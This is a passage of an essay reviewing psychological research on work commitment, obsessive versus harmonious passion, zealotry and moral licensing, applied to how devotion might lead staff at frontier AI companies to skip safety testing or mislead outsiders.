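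Some of the benefit may have come from how commitment firms treated their staff. In *Walking the Talk*, Burton and O'Reilly (2004) used the same project to separate leaders' professed values from their employment practices. High-commitment practices usually include training, promotion from within and profit sharing. Both values and practices were associated with more listings and fewer failures, and each strengthened the effect of the other. Burton and O'Reilly noted that other studies had produced mixed results, with some finding no improvement in performance.

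Hannan and colleagues suggested that commitment worked in Silicon Valley partly because it was unusual there. When most employers treat jobs as temporary, a company that offers more than that may get extra loyalty. This advantage would be harder to repeat in frontier AI, where every large company claims a grand purpose.

Firms that changed their founder's blueprint were also about three times as likely to fail as those that kept it, whereas hiring an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference to the failure rate. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to protect its culture, and might justify the time Dario Amodei spends on it. But Hannan told Rigoglioso that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company grows, and that moving to them from a commitment or star model is dangerous. Anthropic has grown so fast that it may face this problem.

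### Committed and passionate employees

Love of a company is also different from devotion to a cause. Dev, the engineer who wants his company to win, would fit well in a commitment firm. Carla, who wants AI to harm nobody, might fit only as long as she thought the company was helping. Most research on commitment at work concerns people's attachment to an employer, so it applies more to people like Dev.

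Employees' commitment to their organization is only weakly linked to their job performance. *Attitudinal organizational commitment and job performance* (Riketta, 2002), a meta-analysis of 111 samples, found an average correlation of 0.20, which amounts to 4% of the variation in performance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, an employee more committed than 84% of colleagues would on average outperform about 58% of them. The correlation was higher for white-collar workers, so the link may be stronger at AI companies. But it was also higher when employees rated their own performance, so self-ratings may have inflated it. Good performance might also cause commitment, since people tend to like places where they do well.

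These studies may not even isolate commitment. Oliveira, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *Are “Different” Employee–Organizational Bonds All That Different?*, compared several kinds of attachment to employers across more than 1,400 studies. Emotional commitment overlapped heavily with identifying with the organisation, being embedded in the job and feeling supported by the employer. So when a company's committed employees do well, part of the reason may be that it is a decent place to work.

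People can also be committed to their occupation without being loyal to any one company. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between occupational commitment and job performance* found a significant link between this commitment and how well people did their main tasks, based on 69 studies. Occupational commitment may better describe the many AI researchers who change employers but keep working on the same problems. Still, someone can be a devoted machine learning engineer without having a view on what AI should be for.

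Studies of passion come closer to the question of exclusivity, because obsessive passion, unlike the harmonious kind, conflicts with the rest of life. *Passion at Work*, a meta-analysis covering 38,481 people in 106 samples up to June 2019, gives these correlations:

| | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.29 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Commitment | 0.71 | 0.33 |
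| Burnout | −0.61 | 0.46 |

Obsessively passionate people also worked longer hours (a correlation of 0.27), but they were not reliably better at their jobs. This counts against the idea that giving up the rest of life makes people more capable. If passion helps performance, someone who cares about their work but leaves early on Thursdays for choir may already be getting most of the benefit.

There are reasons to be cautious about this. Burnout might turn harmonious passion into the obsessive kind, or a bad manager might cause both burnout and obsession. The correlation between obsessive passion and performance also varied widely between studies, so obsession may help a good deal in some settings. And because the measure of obsession is based on whether people feel that an activity controls them, someone who calmly chose to give up everything else for a mission could score low. Ben might be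 such a person, although his attitude could change after a few years.

### Returns to long hours

Devotion also gives people more time to work, which is probably its most visible effect at AI companies. If output rose in proportion to hours, someone working the 100-hour weeks reported at the biggest labs would get two and a half times as much done as someone working 40 hours.

Output doesn't keep rising in proportion to hours worked. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) examined records of munition workers, most of them women, whose output was easy to measure. Their output rose in proportion to hours worked up to a weekly threshold. Beyond that, each extra hour still added output, but less than the one before.

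Those diminishing returns don't by themselves show that long hours reduce total output, but returns can turn negative once the following week is counted. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel examined hours in adjacent weeks, hypothesizing that a long week leaves workers too little time to recover and that their later work suffers. As a hypothetical example, an engineer might complete 58 units of work in a 60-hour week and 62 in a 70-hour week. If tiredness from the extra ten hours then reduces the following week's output by five units, the four-unit gain becomes a net loss of one.

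Munitions work is very different from research. A researcher may have a valuable idea in the shower at the end of an 80-hour week, and being a month ahead of a competitor may justify a lot of inefficiency. But a tired engineer may also introduce a mistake that nobody notices for months, whereas a munitions worker who slows down just makes fewer shells. Pencavel also linked his findings to research on long hours, accidents and injuries. For someone building a dangerous technology, mistakes from overwork could matter more than the lost output.

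### Effective at what?

The evidence is enough to conclude that sharing a mission makes people work harder and that firms built on commitment can do well. The evidence that total devotion makes people or firms more effective is much weaker. In the election experiment, keener believers did not produce more than other believers, and obsessive passion was not reliably associated with better performance in other research.

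These findings concern only ability, and only part of it. Researchers counted letters, stock market listings and performance ratings. They did not measure whether committed people noticed risks outside their goal, which is where one would expect single-minded people to do badly. They also did not test whether committed people cared about anyone their work might hurt or were honest with outsiders, and a company can go public quickly while misleading its customers.

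In the election experiment, students stuffed letters faster for the candidate they supported, whether that was Obama or Romney. Believing in the cause made them work harder whether or not the belief was right. The two campaigns had opposing goals, so the extra effort can't have been good for the country in both cases.

Besley and Ghatak's model does not include a bystander whom success would harm, but we can add one. Suppose that a successful project would harm the public by an amount *h*. The expected harm is the probability of success times *h*, which is 0.3*h* with the indifferent worker and 0.4*h* with the believer. Hiring the believer therefore raises the expected harm by a third. If the project is a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models, *h* is negative and the public is better off with the believer.

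A committed team may also take longer to notice or correct a wrong goal. Besley and Ghatak warned that matching workers to a mission can make an organisation more resistant to change, because people who joined for one purpose lose motivation when someone imposes another. In an AI company, this resistance could be a safeguard if executives tried to abandon safety for profit, but it would be a danger if the founders' theory of how to make AI safe turned out to be mistaken, since the company would be full of people who joined because they believed it.

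## When does devotion turn into zealotry?

People who are devoted to a good goal may come to accept harmful ways of reaching it. They become zealots when their commitment overrides the limits that most people place on their own conduct. Psychologists have studied this change mainly among political and religious activists, and several have concluded that the danger depends less on how much people care about a cause than on whether it displaces their other concerns.

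### Two kinds of passion

The distinction between harmonious and obsessive passion comes from the dualistic model of passion, which Robert Vallerand and colleagues published in 2003. Vallerand's *The role of passion in sustainable psychological well-being* defines passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that people like or love, find important, see as part of who they are, and regularly spend time and energy on. According to his research group, the Laboratoire de Recherche sur le Comportement Social, harmonious passion develops when people freely accept an activity as important, while obsessive passion develops when they feel pressure, from themselves or from others, because something else, such as self-esteem, depends on the activity.

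Suppose Ana and Ben spend a month on a safety method that turns out not to work. Ana is disappointed, but she still takes pride in her singing. Ben's self-respect depends on his work, so he feels worthless and stays until midnight trying to rescue the method.

Researchers measure the two passions with a questionnaire adaptable to any cause. In *Ideological Passion and Radical Activism* (2021), Jocelyn Bélanger, a psychologist who has led much of the research on passion and extremism, worked with Adam-Troian and other colleagues to give a version to Republicans, who rated six statements for each kind of passion from 1 to 7. One harmonious statement was that involvement in the party lets them have a variety of experiences, and one obsessive statement was that involvement is "so exciting that I sometimes lose control over it". Four more statements measured commitment: whether people like the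 party, find it important, spend a lot of time on it and consider it a passion. This commitment score is the closest measure of intensity in the research.

A person can have both a harmonious and an obsessive passion for the same activity, as *The Motivational Underpinnings of Intentions to Use Doping in Sport* points out. People who score high on one tend to score fairly high on the other, so researchers usually estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. There is no official cutoff score for being obsessed. In most of the American political samples, the average was about 2 out of 7 for obsessive passion and about 4 for harmonious passion.

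### How one need crowds out the rest

Vallerand's model does not by itself explain why obsessive passion would lead people to harm others. *To the Fringe and Back* (Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation. People have several basic needs, such as safety, love and esteem, and these needs normally limit one another. A soldier may want to be admired for heroism, but also wants to stay alive. Most people are therefore moderate, because they avoid behaviour that sacrifices any one need too badly.

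Sometimes one need grows so strong that the others stop restraining it, which Kruglanski and colleagues call motivational imbalance. A starving person, for example, may steal or eat things that would normally disgust them. The greater the imbalance, the more extreme the behaviour a person will consider. Someone who helps at a soup kitchen still has time for a career and friends, while someone who devotes their life to the poor gives up much more.

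As this example suggests, the theory does not treat all extremism as bad. Kruglanski and colleagues counted Mother Teresa and Albert Schweitzer as extreme because few people would accept so much self-denial. *The Call of the Wild* (Kruglanski, Szumowska and Kopetz, 2021) argued that helpful and harmful extremism share a single mechanism. *Living on the Edge* (Moskalenko and Kruglanski, 2025) added that the outcome depends more on the path a person takes than on the psychology driving them. If they are right, nobody can tell from the strength of a developer's devotion whether it will do good or harm.

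Beliefs and peers help decide the direction devotion takes. A story that ranks one value above all others can keep people focused on a single goal. Respected peers make the story more believable and reward people who act on it with approval and status. Most zealots lack the skill and resources to do more than modest harm, but that is less reassuring about people who run a frontier AI company.

Imbalance is also hard to sustain, because neglected needs tend to return. Marriage or a serious illness may bring someone back to moderation, but this can take a while. Kruglanski and colleagues cited research in which members of militant far-right groups stayed for ten years on average, which is a very long time in AI.

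### From one goal to harmful means

*The sociocognitive processes of ideological obsession* (Bélanger, 2021) combines these ideas into a sequence that begins with a frustrated need, especially the need to feel that one matters. Someone who has suffered failure or humiliation finds a cause that promises to make them significant. Bélanger had political violence in mind, but Ben can illustrate what happens next.

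1. One goal becomes dominant. Ben's self-worth now depends on his company releasing a safe model before a reckless rival releases a dangerous one.
2. Ben's mind suppresses other goals while he pursues this one, which psychologists call goal shielding. He had promised some outside testers two weeks with the model. A year ago the promise would have nagged at him, but now he hardly thinks of it.
3. When a colleague reminds him, Ben tells himself that the testers never find anything, that the rival would not have invited any, and that a delay could cost lives. This is moral disengagement, which means ways of thinking that switch off the guilt a person would normally feel about harmful conduct.
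4. Ben accepts a harmful means to the goal. He cancels the testing and tells the testers that the model isn't ready.

Bélanger emphasised that each of these steps can happen to anyone. Giner-Sorolla, Leidner and Castano (2011) similarly argued in *Paths to Moral Certainty* that violent extremists do not start out abnormal. Goal shielding is often useful, since it is hard to finish a difficult proof while worrying about other chores. It becomes dangerous when the forgotten goal is keeping a promise or not hurting someone.

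Bélanger also described research on means that serve one goal while damaging others. The more a means seemed to damage other goals, the more effective people thought it was, apparently because they believed in "no pain, no gain". Ben may therefore take his broken engagement as a sign that his work is succeeding, even though it shows only that the work has damaged another part of his life.

### Evidence for the steps

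*Passion and moral disengagement* (Bélanger, Schumpe and colleagues, 2019) tested the later steps. Environmentalists with more obsessive passion were more morally disengaged, and those who were more disengaged were more supportive of violence. Harmonious passion was associated with support for peaceful action instead. The pattern was similar among Democrats. When the researchers put some people into a harmonious frame of mind and others into an obsessive one, the harmonious group was less morally disengaged and, through that, less supportive of violence. A last study manipulated moral disengagement itself, and the results fitted the same account. These experiments make it harder to argue that people who support violence simply happen to be obsessive as well.

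In another test, which Bélanger described in the 2021 review, environmentalists watched the faces of people who supported the oil industry gradually turn into statues or dolls, and pressed a key when a face no longer looked human. Those with more obsessive passion pressed it sooner, and those who pressed sooner were more supportive of violence against opponents. The test is useful because it would be hard to fake. It also matters for goodwill, since a good steward has to keep seeing the people who stand in the way as people.

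*Ideological Passion and Radical Activism* covers goal shielding and the wish to matter. In the first of its three studies, Bélanger and colleagues asked 238 Republicans how often they felt humiliated, ashamed or laughed at, and how much they supported radical action, including physically attacking Democrats. Each standard deviation increase in obsessive passion was associated with an increase in support for radical action of 0.32 standard deviations among people who rarely felt humiliated and 0.95 among those who often did. Harmonious passion was not reliably associated with support in either group.

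The second study was an experiment with 612 supporters of Black Lives Matter. Some wrote about a time when others ridiculed them personally, some wrote about ridicule of the movement, and some wrote nothing. The link between obsessive passion and radical action was 0.23 in the group that wrote nothing and 0.57 in the group that recalled personal ridicule. Recalling ridicule of the movement did not strengthen the link, so obsessively passionate supporters seem to have been defending themselves more than the cause.

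In the third study, 416 environmentalists wrote about a time when people had admired them, a time when people had admired environmentalists, or the last time they watched television. They then rated statements about goal shielding, such as "I cannot think of anything else" when thinking about the environmental cause. Obsessive passion was strongly linked to goal shielding among those who wrote about television (0.72), but less so among those who recalled being admired themselves (0.49). People who reported more goal shielding were more supportive of radical action.

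This fits the theory, but not perfectly. Recalling admiration only slightly weakened the overall link between obsessive passion and radical action, and the change could have been due to chance. People who reported more goal shielding were also more willing to take part in peaceful activism, to about the same degree. Concentrating on a cause may simply make people more willing to act for it, whether in good ways or bad.

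It is also unclear how well a theory that starts with humiliation fits frontier AI developers, many of whom are rich and widely admired. The theory might fit someone who lost a power struggle at a previous company, or whose colleagues spent years mocking their worries about AI.

Cruelty seems to matter too. *The dark tetrad personality traits moderate the relationship between ideological passion* (2022) reports that sadism strengthened the link between obsessive passion and violent activism among Democrats, Republicans and Black Lives Matter supporters. The average results therefore probably overstate the danger for people who don't enjoy hurting others.

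If an obsessive person's self-worth depends on a cause, criticism of the cause may backfire. When Bélanger and colleagues showed American Muslims messages against joining ISIS, those at greater risk of obsession reported *more* support for the group afterwards. In related experiments, critical messages reduced support for violence if people could first express their core values. Publicly calling an AI company a reckless cult might likewise make its most obsessive staff more devoted, though nobody has tested this.

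Obsession can also fade. In another experiment, people with an obsessive passion for an activity spent a week combining it with new goals, for instance by exercising with friends. Two weeks later they were less obsessive about it.

### Reasoning from very large stakes

Utilitarians judge an action by its consequences for everyone, while deontologists hold that some actions, such as lying or killing, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. In *By any means necessary*, Snook, Bouhelal and colleagues (2025) tested whether either way of reasoning changes the link between obsessive passion and violent intentions. They surveyed 209 Democrats, 114 Republicans and 340 police cadets in Kazakhstan. In all three groups, the link was stronger among people who reasoned in a more utilitarian way. The researchers found the same pattern in an experiment with 280 Democrats, in which they induced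 an obsessive frame of mind. Deontological reasoning made no difference to the link in any of the studies.

This matters for people who believe that the future of humanity depends on their work. Suppose a developer thinks that her company's success would reduce the risk of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 800,000 lives in expectation:

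0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000

A broken promise, or even a death, looks tiny compared with that number. Dario Amodei's 2022 estimate of a 20 to 30 percent chance of disaster would allow for far larger numbers. The cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried also reasoned about risk in terms of expected value.

A careful utilitarian has many reasons not to lie or break promises. The company's success might do less good than she thinks, or even increase the risk. If the lie came out, regulators and rivals would stop trusting her, which could also lead to deaths. But these consequences can only restrain her if she thinks of them, and an obsessive person may suppress these inconvenient thoughts. This would explain why utilitarian reasoning and obsession are worse together, although Snook and colleagues did not show that this is the reason.

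Their findings concern the link between obsession and violent intentions, so they do not show that utilitarians are generally more violent. They also do not show that estimates of enormous stakes are wrong, since an obsessive person can still calculate them correctly. They give no reason to think that hiring people with firm moral rules would solve the problem, because deontological reasoning did not weaken the link. The participants were party supporters and police cadets, whose intentions may be a poor guide to how people reason when they think extinction is at stake.

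### Heroes and villains

Bélanger, Snook and colleagues (2026), in *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism*, showed 202 Democrats and 232 Republicans pictures of a hero and a villain and asked how much they identified with each. Those with more obsessive passion identified more with the villain, and those who identified with the villain were more supportive of political violence. Identifying with the hero had no reliable link to support for violence.

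The researchers explain this by proposing that obsessive people come to see villains as people who do what is necessary, and sometimes see heroes as naive or harmful, without thinking of themselves as evil. In a later study of 236 environmentalists, those who identified with villains tended to rate villains' actions as justified and heroes' actions as harmful. If this carries over to AI companies, staff who take pride in doing the dirty work that others are too squeamish to do may be more worrying than those who believe they are saving the world.

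The experiments give this account only modest support. In one, 315 environmentalists wrote about a time when their involvement in the cause either fit well with the rest of their lives or was hard to control. Those who wrote about involvement that was hard to control identified slightly more with villains. Their support for violence averaged 1.56 out of 7, compared with 1.40 in the other group, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers also did not check whether the writing had changed anyone's passion.

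In another experiment, 179 Black Lives Matter supporters wrote a story about themselves, either as a truly evil person harming someone or as someone having lunch. Those who wrote the evil story supported violence more afterwards, with an effect size of about 0.36. But imagining yourself hurting people might make violence seem more acceptable for a while without changing how you see yourself.

The researchers also looked at why villains appeal to obsessive people, in studies of 277 American Muslims and 294 Republicans. In both groups, people with more obsessive passion saw the villain as warmer, meaning more sincere and good-natured. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis for the Republican study in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results. In that study, the link between identifying with the villain and supporting violence fell just short of statistical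 significance.

### From politics to the workplace

Nearly all these studies measured what people said they would support or do. Very few participants endorsed violence. In the moral identity studies, both the Democrats and the first group of Republicans averaged 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant strong disagreement. So the correlations largely reflect differences between people who flatly rejected violence and those who rejected it a little less firmly. Some participants may also have hidden their real views.

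Many of the studies were correlational, so they can't rule out that a taste for violence leads people to become obsessive about a cause, rather than the reverse. The experiments changed people's state of mind only briefly, usually with a writing task, which is a poor approximation of years spent on a mission.

Bélanger was also an author of all the main studies described so far, so the field needs more replications by other groups. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a meta-analysis of earlier research by a team led by Michael Wolfowicz, provides some outside support. It estimated that the association with violent intentions was more than three times as large for obsessive passion as for harmonious passion. However, its independence depends on the studies it includes, and Wolfowicz has since worked with Bélanger.

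None of these researchers studied engineers. An AI developer is unlikely to attack a competitor's staff, but might be tempted to do things like skip a test or mislead a regulator. Research on ordinary jobs is more relevant to that kind of misconduct. *Motivational climates, work passion, and behavioral consequences* (2022) combined a survey of 259 pairs of leaders and subordinates with an experiment on 174 part-time master's students. It linked obsessive passion to unethical behaviour for the sake of the job, and harmonious passion to taking initiative.

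The same research suggests that employers can encourage either kind of passion. It linked obsessive passion to a performance climate, in which people compete with one another, and harmonious passion to a mastery climate, in which they focus on learning and improving. The "super cut-throat" reviews that a former OpenAI employee described to the BBC sound like a performance climate. If so, a company that hires balanced people could still make them obsessive.

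Obsessive employees may also affect their colleagues. The psychologist Ide Katrine Birkeland followed 1,200 Norwegian graduates in a trade union for almost a year. The BI Norwegian Business School (2014) reported that between 40 and 45 percent had a high degree of harmonious passion for their jobs, and that obsessive passion affected the people around those who felt it.

Employers may nevertheless favour obsessive people. In experiments described by Science Times (2022), participants imagined applying for jobs or promotions in workplaces focused mainly on profit and performance. Most expected obsessive passion to bring more success there. In the research on actual performance, however, obsessive passion had no reliable benefit.

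Observers may also draw moral conclusions from a colleague's passion. *Passion as a Moral Cue* (2026), a set of five studies with 1,849 participants, examines how seeing someone as obsessively or harmoniously passionate affects what observers expect of that person morally and which roles they would assign. AI companies rely on such judgments when they hire and promote, but the studies are evidence only of how trustworthy passionate people *seem*. An interviewer could be badly wrong about a candidate who talks calmly about giving up everything for the mission.

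### Strength and exclusivity

The largest study in this area, *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries. In most countries these were supporters of the governing party, and elsewhere they were Muslims or Hindus. The study compared the twelve factors most strongly linked to violent intentions in earlier research, including commitment to the cause.

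Violent intentions were most clearly associated with obsessive passion, a readiness to justify violence, and a feeling that others discriminate against one's group. Commitment had a smaller and less consistent association, and harmonious passion had no stable one. Knowing which ideology people supported added little. In a separate sample of 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons, obsessive passion and the readiness to justify violence were again clearly linked to violent intentions. The result for obsessive passion is more informative, since people who justify violence would be expected to be more willing to use it.

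The correlations with support for radical or violent action in the two multi-study papers by Bélanger's group show commitment in more detail. The first three samples in this table come from *Ideological Passion and Radical Activism*, and the others from the moral identity studies.

| Sample | Obsessive passion | Harmonious passion | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 238 Republicans | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
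| 612 Black Lives Matter supporters | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 416 environmentalists | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 202 Democrats | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 232 Republicans | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 277 American Muslims | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 294 Republicans | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 236 environmentalists | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

More committed people were somewhat more supportive of violence in every sample. But they also tended to be more obsessive, and one can adjust for this. Among the Democrats, commitment had a correlation of 0.60 with obsessive passion, so its correlation with support for violence when obsessive passion is held constant is

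(0.10 − 0.60 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.35²)) ≈ −0.15

The same calculation gives a figure between −0.15 and 0.05 in seven of the eight samples. People in these samples who cared more about the cause supported violence about as much as, or slightly less than, equally obsessive people who cared less. The exception is the Black Lives Matter sample, where the figure is 0.23.

This is good evidence that caring deeply about a cause does not by itself make people accept harmful means. Ana's commitment is no reason to distrust her. The evidence against Ben is weaker than it may look, because the questionnaire for obsessive passion covers both being unable to think of anything but the cause and losing control over one's involvement. Researchers add the answers together, so the scores cannot separate the effect of a narrow life from the effect of losing control.

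Adjusting for obsessive passion could also make commitment look safer than it is. If years of intense commitment tend to turn into obsession, as they might at a company where people work 80 hours a week, then holding obsession constant hides one of the ways commitment leads to harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow committed people who aren't obsessive for several years and see how many become so.

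## Does believing that the work is good excuse bad conduct?

Ben lied to the outside testers because he had almost stopped thinking about anything except beating a rival. A developer who isn't obsessed might tell the same lie because they believe their work is good. Perhaps they feel that years of work on safety have earned them some leeway. Psychologists call this moral licensing, which means behaving worse after doing, or being credited with, something good. Or perhaps they admire their company so much that a lie told on its behalf doesn't seem wrong. This kind of admiration is called an organisational halo, which is members' idealised belief in the goodness of their organisation's mission, morals and people.

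### The hiring experiment

Research on licensing grew quickly after the psychologists Monin and Miller published a set of experiments on prejudice in 2001. *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024) describes one of them. Participants chose someone for an imaginary job, and some could choose a Black woman. They then considered a second job. Those who had picked the Black woman were more willing to prefer a White man for it than people who had not had the chance to pick her. Apparently, having shown that they weren't prejudiced, they worried less about making a choice that might look prejudiced.

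*Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?* describes two mechanisms psychologists have proposed for how good deeds might excuse bad ones. In the moral credits model, people keep a rough tally of their good and bad deeds, and someone whose good deeds far outweigh the bad feels free to do a bad one. In the moral credentials model, past good deeds establish a person's good character, so a later questionable act no longer seems to be a transgression.

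Suppose Ben spends a year persuading his company to publish its safety tests, and then leaves an embarrassing result out of a report. If he is using credits, he knows the omission is wrong but thinks his earlier good work outweighs it. If he is relying on credentials, he sees nothing wrong, because he assumes that someone who fought so hard for publication would only leave out a result for a good reason, and his colleagues may assume the same. Credentials seem more dangerous, because credits run out as Ben uses them, while a good reputation can excuse one omission after another until somebody checks.

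### How the evidence shrank

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect size of 0.31. It also found that published studies tended to report larger effects than unpublished ones.

The studies were small, which makes this a serious problem. They had about 81 participants each on average. If a study divides *N* people equally between two groups, the standard error of *d*, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move the result, is roughly

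2 / √*N* = 2 / √81 ≈ 0.22

A result normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, so a typical study needed an effect of around 0.44, well above the average of 0.31. If journals mostly accept significant results, they will publish the studies that overestimated the effect by luck and reject many of the others.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this. They started from a slightly later meta-analysis and fixed errors in its data, including an effect of about 0.5 that had been entered as more than 3. The remaining 76 independent results averaged 0.27. They then corrected this average in two ways. The first method plots each study's effect against its standard error and extends the line to a standard error of zero, where chance would not affect the result. This gave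 an estimate of −0.05, essentially no effect. The second estimates how likely researchers are to publish a non-significant result and adjusts the average to account for it, which gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

Attempts to repeat the original work also gave smaller effects. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) compares Monin and Miller's effect of 0.87 with the 0.15 that a group of laboratories found when they repeated the research with 3,134 people. If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.87 means the average person with moral credentials shows more bias than about 81% of people without them. At 0.15, the figure is 56%.

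Xiao and colleagues then repeated the hiring experiment online with 932 people. They registered their methods and had them reviewed before collecting data, which left little room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They found no reliable effect, which Chambers called "a resounding non-replication". Štěpán Bahník, a reviewer, suggested that the meaning of the task might have changed. Twenty years ago people may have felt they were choosing a Black applicant despite her race, whereas now they may feel they are choosing her because of it. If so, the choice might no longer give people much of a credential, and the failed replication would be weaker evidence against licensing in general.

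A broader test had a similar result, though. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues had doctoral students repeat studies randomly chosen from the literature, with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. About three-quarters of the 25 findings they examined had originally shown licensing. Only two did this time, and one of those was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Five showed the opposite pattern, moral consistency, in which one good act leads to more good conduct. The rest showed neither effect.

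Experiments with the same starting point can produce conflicting results. Ferguson and colleagues describe three in which people wrote about their own good qualities. In one, they then gave less to charity, in another they behaved more generously, and in the third the writing made no difference. Earlier meta-analyses handled such conflicts poorly because they included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing.

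Ferguson and colleagues included the others as well, for a total of 217 effects and 31,242 participants. Licensing appeared reliably, with an effect size of 0.25, only in studies that gave people an opportunity to do something bad, such as cheating. It did not appear reliably in studies that measured whether people did less good, for instance by giving less to charity. Consistency appeared reliably only in studies where researchers made a small request for help and then a larger one. For example, people who agreed to help publicise a blood drive were later more likely to sign up to give blood. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that no current theory readily explains these results. The licensing effect for bad behaviour isn't reassuring, though, because misconduct is what one would worry about in an AI developer.

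In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer the best explanation so far for the mixed record. They sorted 115 experiments by whether anyone was watching the participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect size was 0.51 when participants were observed and −0.01 when they were not. This suggests that licensing is mostly about reputation. People who have just shown others that they are decent can risk looking a little worse, but a good deed gives them no such leeway when no one is watching. It would also explain why so many replications failed, since researchers ran many of them online, where participants are largely anonymous.

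Still, Rotella and colleagues compared separate experiments, and those with an audience may differ from the rest in other ways. If reputation were the main concern, one might also expect people who cared more about others' opinions to express less prejudice, but Xiao and colleagues did not find this. If the reputational account is right, licensing should be weakest when a developer is working alone with a test result that nobody else has seen, and strongest in front of an audience that already admires the developer's record on safety.

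### When the employer does the good deed

An employee may also take credit for an employer's good deeds. List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested this by hiring more than 3,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker had to transcribe ten scanned scraps of German text. Workers received a tenth of their pay in advance and could cheat by reporting that a readable image was illegible or by keeping the advance without finishing the job. Some learned that the firm would give the equivalent of 5% of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programmes. This table shows the results for workers on the same wage.

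| What workers learned about a donation | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.9% |
| The firm would donate (told after accepting the job) | 24.7% |
| The firm would donate on workers' behalf (told after accepting the job) | 27.1% |
| The firm would donate (told before accepting the job) | 22.6% |

Across both messages, 25.9% of workers who heard about the donation after accepting the job cheated. That is 24% more than in the group that heard nothing, the headline figure in the published version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. Only the "on behalf of" message produced a statistically significant increase on its own. This fits the idea of licensing, because that wording gives workers a share of the credit, but the difference between the two messages could easily be due to chance.

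People who join an AI company for its mission know about the mission before they accept the job, so the last row of the table is the closest to their situation. List and Momeni could not distinguish that row from the first. Workers who heard about the donation early could turn the job down, but about 95% of people accepted in every group, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a mission attracts a particular kind of person.

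Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite effect. They hired 697 people on the same marketplace to make five market research calls for an eyewear firm and leave voicemails if nobody answered. The researchers secretly owned all the phone numbers, so they knew which calls people had made. Some workers read that the firm gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold, while others read that customers got a second pair free. Those who worked for the charitable firm falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls on average, about the same reduction as from having workers sign an honesty pledge. But the charity did not reduce false claims for bonuses, which took more elaborate lies because workers had to invent answers to a survey.

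Burbano and Chiles also asked about 200 full-time employees how they would behave in such a job. The firm's charity made people less willing to lie if they believed that the firm was doing good, apparently because they would feel worse about lying to it. It made people who didn't believe this more willing to lie. A company that talks about its mission to sceptical staff might therefore do more harm than one that keeps quiet.

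One result from the phone calls does fit licensing. Workers who said they volunteered for charities were more likely to misreport. However, people who lie about phone calls may also lie about volunteering.

In *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2022) describe a larger experiment in which some of the 3,907 workers received a message about the employer's ethics code or its social and environmental values. These messages reduced the share who skipped part of the work by about three percentage points, from roughly 20%, and reduced false bonus claims by two to five points. Among all the workers, the effect on skipped work was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. When they excluded the tenth of workers who had spent the least time on the page with the message, the effect was larger, and significant without the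 adjustment.

These experiments suggest that an employer's good deeds can increase or reduce misconduct, depending on the wording and on whether workers believe in them. However, the workers had known their employer for less than an hour, and the employer was always the victim. An AI developer who misleads a regulator is probably trying to help the company, and someone who would feel terrible about lying to a good employer may be quite willing to lie on its behalf.

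### Meaningful work and commitment

Devoted people, unlike most online workers, think their work is important, which may make licensing less likely. *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?*, a manuscript by Ong and colleagues, reports three studies of the question. In the first, 152 working adults described their jobs and employers, and said how much they volunteered and how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. In the third, supervisors rated how helpful 215 employees were to their colleagues.

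The second study was an experiment with 240 Mechanical Turk workers. Some read about Amazon's environmental and charitable projects, and others about its commercial success. Each person also read either a scientist's story about how the workers' answers had made useful research possible, or a worker's story about how the site had helped with money and skills. Among people who read the scientist's story, those who learned about Amazon's good deeds offered to donate $16.29 of a possible $50 prize, compared with $11.26 for those who read about its commercial success. Among people who read the worker's story, those who learned about the good deeds offered less, $11.40 compared with $13.83, but that difference could be due to chance.

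Across the three studies, working for a socially responsible organisation had a correlation of 0.13 with helpful behaviour among people who found their work meaningful, and −0.08 among those who did not. Meaningful work therefore went with consistency and less meaningful work with licensing, but both links are tiny, corresponding to less than 2% and less than 1% of the variation in behaviour. The negative one only just reached statistical significance. The published version, *When corporate social responsibility motivates employee citizenship behavior* (Ong, Mayer and colleagues, 2018), draws on three field studies, and its summary mentions only the positive effect for people with significant work. The evidence for licensing among people who find their work less meaningful is therefore weaker than the evidence for consistency among those who find it meaningful.

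Ong and colleagues measured generosity and helpfulness, which are different from honesty. Someone can stay late to help a colleague with a misleading report.

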